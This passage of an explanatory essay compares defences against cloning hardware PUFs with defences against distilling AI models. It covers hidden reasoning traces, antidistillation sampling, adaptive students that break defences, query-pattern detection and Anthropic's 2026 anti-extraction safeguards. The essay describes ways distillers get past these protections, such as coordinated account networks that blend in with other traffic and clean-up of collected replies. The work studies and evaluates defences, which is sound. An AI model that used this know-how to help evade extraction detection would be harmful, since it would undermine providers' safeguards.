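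Other designers tried to get the benefit of a hash from a few extra logic gates. In one protocol, the chip receives an incomplete challenge and fills in the missing bits at random. The server has a software model of the PUF, so it can try every way of filling in those bits and check whether the model's output matches the response for any of them.

Delvaux, who had also worked on the lockdown protocol, attacked five of these schemes, all published in 2016 and 2017, in *Machine-Learning Attacks on PolyPUFs, OB-PUFs, RPUFs, LHS-PUFs, and PUF–FSMs* (2019). He found efficient ways to impersonate the chip in all five and concluded that such light logic gives too little protection against learning algorithms. This is probably because the schemes leave some statistical link between the challenge and the output. A learner can exploit a weak link if it has enough pairs, but nobody knows how to find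 a link through a good hash.

### Why a model can't hash its answers

A bank can check whether a card's response matches its records by comparing hashes, so it doesn't need the response itself. Somebody who asks a model for a translation or a computer program has nothing to compare the answer with, so a hash of it would be useless. Encrypting the answer doesn't help either, because the person copying the model is a customer, and customers must be able to decrypt the answers they receive.

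A model that only accepts or rejects, for example by recognising a face, is the closest case to the bank's. But a hash can't hide a one-bit answer, and Tramèr and colleagues copied several types of model from labels alone.

The lockdown idea applies somewhat better to AI models, since a provider can cap how many answers each account receives. But a software company may legitimately need millions of answers, far more than a card has to give over its lifetime.

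### Withholding the reasoning

Most providers stopped returning detailed token probabilities after researchers used them to recover part of a model's weights. The reasoning trace is the most valuable detail for distillation, and the large providers now hide or shorten it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning and that Anthropic does the same for Claude 4.

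*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of four defences that change a reply before the customer sees it. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on replies to 10,000 prompts from the teacher, Qwen3-14B. The defences were rewording the reply at three strengths, replacing 5, 15 or 30 per cent of replies with deliberately wrong ones, cutting replies off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and removing the reasoning to leave only the final answer. The table gives the strongest version of each. Its last column shows how the teacher's own replies scored on the mathematics test after the same treatment.

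| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, coding | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| 30% wrong replies | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that substantially hurt the student model, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that a program contains its own reasoning steps, which would explain why coding did not suffer. The coding test has 164 problems, so the apparent improvement from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent amounts to four problems and is probably noise.

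The teacher's score of 12.6 per cent is strange, because Jiang removed the reasoning from replies the teacher had already written, which should have left the final answers unchanged. Such a large fall suggests that the removal often deleted the answer too, or left it in a form that the marking program didn't recognise. Jiang interprets the fall as the harm to honest users from losing the reasoning. But if many of the mathematics replies had no usable answer, the student trained on damaged data, and the drop to 31.4 per cent overstates how effective hiding the reasoning is. The student ended up well below its level before training, which Jiang attributes to its learning to skip steps, but damaged data would also explain it.

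The ten experiments don't include the untrained student, so they don't show how much the student gained from the teacher. If it gained little, most defences had little to remove. Jiang also cautions that both models come from the same family, which may make distillation easier, and that the experiments simulate only the simplest attacker, who asks each question once and trains on the answers.

Anthropic has tested how summarising its own models' reasoning affects students trained on it. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in software projects. A student trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The reasoning mattered for coding here, unlike in Jiang's experiment, perhaps because Jiang's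 test involves writing single short functions, while fixing a bug in a large project takes many steps.

The comparison shows how much full reasoning adds to a summary, but not how much a summary helps compared with no summary. *The Distillation Game* has some evidence on that. Student models trained on the summaries that commercial models show to customers still gained a good deal of ability, and the paper warns against assuming that summaries remove the risk.

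### Altering the answers

Jiang's results suggest that rewording generally protects little, because a reworded reply that is still correct and keeps its meaning contains nearly everything the student could have learned from the original. Jiang presents this as an observation about one pair of models, not a proof.

Random errors have a different weakness because they average out over many pairs. If each numerical answer is off by a random amount, the average of 100 answers to similar questions is off by only about a tenth as much. An honest customer who asks once gets the full error, so random noise harms customers more than it harms someone collecting pairs in bulk. Similarly, randomly flipping PUF responses only increased the number of pairs that logistic regression needed to clone the PUF.

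*Model Privacy* (2025) offers a general framework that defines what the attacker and the defender each want, measures how well a defence works, and analyses the trade-off between a model's usefulness and its resistance to copying. In this framework, the structure of the alterations to a model's answers matters as well as their size, because errors that push every copy in the same wrong direction don't average out. The consistent false answers in Shafran and colleagues' experiment were errors of this kind.

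Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, applies this idea to a language model. The provider doesn't know which student a competitor will train, so it uses a small open model as a stand-in. It makes two slightly changed copies of the stand-in, one a little worse at the task and one a little better. Whenever the teacher is about to choose a token *t*, the provider computes

Δ(*t*) = [log *p*<sub>worse</sub>(*t*) − log *p*<sub>better</sub>(*t*)] / 2ε

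where ε is the size of the change. A token has a high Δ if the worse copy is more likely to write it than the better copy, which means that training on this token should make a student worse. The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*t*)/τ + λΔ(*t*))

τ is the temperature, which controls how random the teacher's sampling is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and their Δ values are 0 and 1. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the second token's weight rises to 0.4 × *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 0.66, which makes it more likely than the first. The reply still consists of tokens that are plausible under the teacher's distribution, but it consistently favours those that would harm a student.

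In Savani and colleagues' main example, a student trained on the undefended teacher's replies scored up to 52 per cent on MMLU. Making the teacher's choices more random lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4 per cent, but the student still scored up to 52 per cent. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by the same amount and the student's score to as low as 40 per cent. In another comparison, a teacher using antidistillation sampling could keep 70 per cent accuracy while its student ended up worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's replies. With added randomness alone, the teacher's accuracy had to drop to 20 per cent to have that effect.

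This method matters mostly to providers that want customers to see their models' reasoning, since a provider that hides the reasoning altogether has little need for it. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method takes extra computing time and can make the reasoning switch to another language halfway through an English question, even if the final answer is right. Customers may dislike these switches.

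*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria et al., 2026) describes garbled syntax and chains of repetition in the output of such defences. Its alternative deletes sentences from a model's reasoning that strongly influence the answer but repeat something the reasoning already contains. The text stays readable, but student models learned less from it in tests with two teacher models and four students.

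#### Testing against a student that adapts

Most of these results assume a passive attacker. Libon and colleagues point out that nearly all evaluations of such defences had assumed an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on the replies unchanged. They propose stating how many queries the attacker can make, how many different prompts they have, and which features the interface offers. A result then applies only to attackers within those limits.

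Libon and colleagues repeated Savani and colleagues' experiment with the same models and 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems. In the original evaluation, the student lost about 40 per cent of its accuracy for a 20 per cent loss by the teacher, in the range where the teacher kept at least 70 per cent accuracy. But ordinary clean-up of the collected replies, which takes no extra queries, was enough to raise the student's accuracy significantly. Libon and colleagues wanted to show that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works, not to find the strongest possible attack. They worry that lawyers and regulators will rely on conclusions that don't state any assumptions.

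*The Distillation Game* reaches a similar conclusion by testing a student that makes no new queries and only gives more weight to the replies that help it most. Against the best existing defences, this raised accuracy on both mathematics tests by roughly half over a student that weighted every reply equally. The defences therefore leaked much more than their original evaluations suggested, and a more resourceful student would presumably learn even more.

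*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that some defences that appear effective immediately after distillation fail once the student model is trained further with reinforcement learning, which a serious developer would normally do next.

These experiments used small models and mostly mathematics problems. Still, PUF designers ran into the same problem when they tested new circuits only against attacks made for older ones, and antidistillation methods have a much shorter track record than PUFs.

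### Watching the queries

The remaining options leave the answers alone and depend on who is asking. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes making a user's computer solve a puzzle before it can read each answer, with harder puzzles as the account's queries reveal more about the model. Most users would hardly notice. But the method estimates how much has been revealed separately for each account, and Anthropic attributes each of the campaigns it alleges to a great many accounts.

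Providers can also try to recognise and stop the collection of responses for distillation. A single request from a distiller can look harmless, but Anthropic says distillation becomes recognisable when variations of one request arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It also describes a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which makes the pattern harder to see.

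*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) considers how well a defence could work in principle if it judged users by a statistical analysis of their queries. A provider wants such a defence to be "complete", meaning that honest users can use the model freely, and "sound", meaning that it catches and stops users who are trying to copy the model.

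A natural way to try to prove that a defence has both properties is to assume that the model belongs to a family that no feasible algorithm can learn from random examples. The provider lets a user continue only if the queries look like a random sample of ordinary ones. Honest users pass this test, while an attacker who passes has, in effect, only random examples and by assumption can't learn the model from them. The difficulty of PAC learning would then guarantee security.

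Karchmer proved that this plan fails for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can represent. A defence for such a model can't be sound if it runs in feasible time and meets a basic form of completeness. The proof assumes that Learning Parity with Noise is very hard. This is the problem of solving a system of equations in bits when some of the right-hand sides are wrong, and cryptographers widely believe that it has no fast solution.

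Under that assumption, an attacker can choose queries that no feasible test can distinguish from ordinary ones, yet learn things from them that a random sample wouldn't reveal. In the same way, an encrypted message looks random to everyone without the key. The hardness theorems for neural networks use similar cryptographic assumptions to show that some models are safe from learners, but here the assumption helps the attacker.

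The theorem rules out a general guarantee of detection from query statistics alone, but only for models that small decision trees can represent, and nobody has shown that a large language model is one. It does not cover defences that use other evidence, such as shared payment methods, or those that cap everybody's volume, hide the reasoning or alter the answers. Detection from queries may still be useful, because real distillers may not bother to disguise their queries as thoroughly as the theorem allows, and a disguise that is feasible in theory may need too many queries to be worthwhile.

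### Anthropic's results of October 2026

Anthropic combined several of these methods to get the 90 to 99 per cent cut it reported in October. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, the estimate counts reasoning tokens, so the number of ordinary answers distillers collect may have fallen much less.

The first method restricts access to the reasoning. Claude's API returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and developers send it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error if the reasoning comes back with a different conversation from the one that produced it. For several models, this check applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse among new accounts.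 For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. On some models, only the account that received the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again.

A two-stage classifier then looks for requests that try to extract the reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives its stated false-positive rate as below 0.1 per cent. If that is a rate per request, a developer who sends 10,000 honest requests a day could have up to ten blocked.

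Accounts that keep trying to copy a model get tighter usage limits or a ban. Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began.

These limits also burden honest customers. Developers have had to change the many programs that shorten or rewrite the earlier part of a long conversation to save space. A developer can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but then Claude continues without it and may use many more tokens. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for some requests that its filters block, including distillation cases, if the filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. An honest customer can therefore pay for a request that a filter blocked by mistake.

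Anthropic also reports giving up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests from distillers. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, each trillion would be worth ten million dollars. Anthropic says companies often have a financial incentive to serve distillers, because distillers pay for what they use and defences are expensive. It urges other companies to build similar defences, because otherwise distillers will turn to models with weaker protection.

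Anthropic says it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past all the new protections together, and it doesn't know how long the gains will last. The estimate also doesn't include how much ability distillers lost. Anthropic's experiment with Opus 4.8 suggests that a distiller with only summaries could still train a student to 71.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, nine points below a student trained on the full reasoning. Cutting reasoning tokens by 99 per cent may therefore reduce the benefit of distillation by a much smaller proportion.

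### Stability and usefulness

The main drawback of these protections is instability, since each XORed component makes a PUF's responses less stable and a single wrong input bit changes a hash's whole output. Because the responses serve only to identify the card, designers can compensate by taking a majority vote over repeated races, correcting errors before hashing, or discarding every response whose race was too close. These repairs take chip area, energy and time, but the bank can identify the card as well as before.

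Defences against copying make an API less useful, and providers have less room to repair the damage because the answer is the product. In Jiang's experiment, replacing 30 per cent of the replies with wrong ones lowered the teacher's mathematics score by 18 points and the student's by about one. Defences can also slow replies. On grade-school mathematics problems, the strongest existing antidistillation method in *The Distillation Game* took 2.9 times as long as the undefended teacher. A faster method that the paper introduces took 1.6 times as long, and most of the stronger method's advantage in protection disappeared when the student adapted.

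Reasoning traces are the main exception, because they are often more useful to a student model than to a customer. Somebody who asks Claude to fix a bug usually wants the corrected program and doesn't need the thousands of tokens of reasoning behind it, so Anthropic can encrypt the reasoning with little loss to most users. But the customer has to receive the complete, working program, and in Jiang's experiment a student trained on such replies without the reasoning coded just as well as one trained with it.
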